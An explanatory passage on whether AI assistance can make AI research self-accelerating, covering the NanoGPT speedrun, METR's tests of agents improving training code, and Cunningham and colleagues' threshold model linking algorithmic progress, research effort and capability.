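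When experiments need little computing power, finding good ideas is a large part of the work. In a contest called the NanoGPT speedrun, entrants compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible, and a run takes only minutes. According to The Decoder, 82 improvements made training 33 times faster, and METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, estimated that people spent roughly 16 hours on each 1% gain. At that rate, the whole speedup took about 5,600 hours, or nearly three years of one person's work. Most of that time went into ideas that failed.

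METR also gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to work on the problem, starting from a program that people had already improved many times. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their gains roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare such an agent to a robot that can pick only the low-hanging apples. Counting a hundred agents as a hundred extra researchers in the formula could therefore overstate their contribution, because they may all find the same easy improvements.

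### Whether the feedback sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues estimated whether AI's help with AI research is enough to keep progress accelerating while people and hardware stay fixed. Their test multiplies three numbers: how much algorithms improve with research effort, how much research effort rises with AI capability, and how much capability rises with better algorithms. Progress keeps accelerating if the product is more than 1.

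They estimated the first number at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both grown about threefold a year. For the third, they measured capability on Epoch AI's index, where each 2.7-fold increase in effective training compute adds about 6.5 points. Each point therefore has to raise research effort by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

To see how close AI was to that threshold, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. They spread this gain over the 16 index points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and the later Claude Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, which is below the threshold. They think the fourfold figure is probably too high, and a twofold gain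 would be only about 4% a point.

But the comparison depends heavily on the other numbers. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, as Anson Ho guessed in 2026, and research inputs still triple, the threshold drops to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. Faster growth in research inputs would raise the threshold again. In a July note on their paper, published by METR (2026), Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill called the calibration "very loose" and wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

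A shortage of experiments could also weaken the feedback as labour grows, but nobody has measured by how much. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) models the same process but leaves this problem for later research. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute or, more cheaply, asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice as much of either. The answers would be most useful for studying new designs if laboratories reported architectures separately from improvements to existing code.

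That division matters because Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results take little computing power to check, as when an agent makes a finished model run faster. They expect less help with architectures, which take a lot of computing power to test. Automated research could therefore produce much better transformers for years before it made rival designs much easier to judge. An agent can write the code for an unfamiliar architecture in an afternoon, but somebody still has to pay for the training runs that show whether it works at a useful size.

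Larger machines may also have influenced which designs researchers looked for. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithm quality and training compute. With 10 units of compute, raising algorithm quality from 5 to 10 doubles capability, but raising it to 20 adds nothing more unless compute also increases. They add that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected larger machines. If hardware stopped improving, researchers could look for designs that make better use of small training runs, as some university groups already do.

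Cunningham and colleagues also ask why nobody has an architecture that is known to lead to superintelligence but needs too much computing power to use. They answer that researchers have little reason to look for such a design and could not confirm that it worked if they found one. Still, people sometimes propose designs that their machines are far too weak to run, as Porter did.
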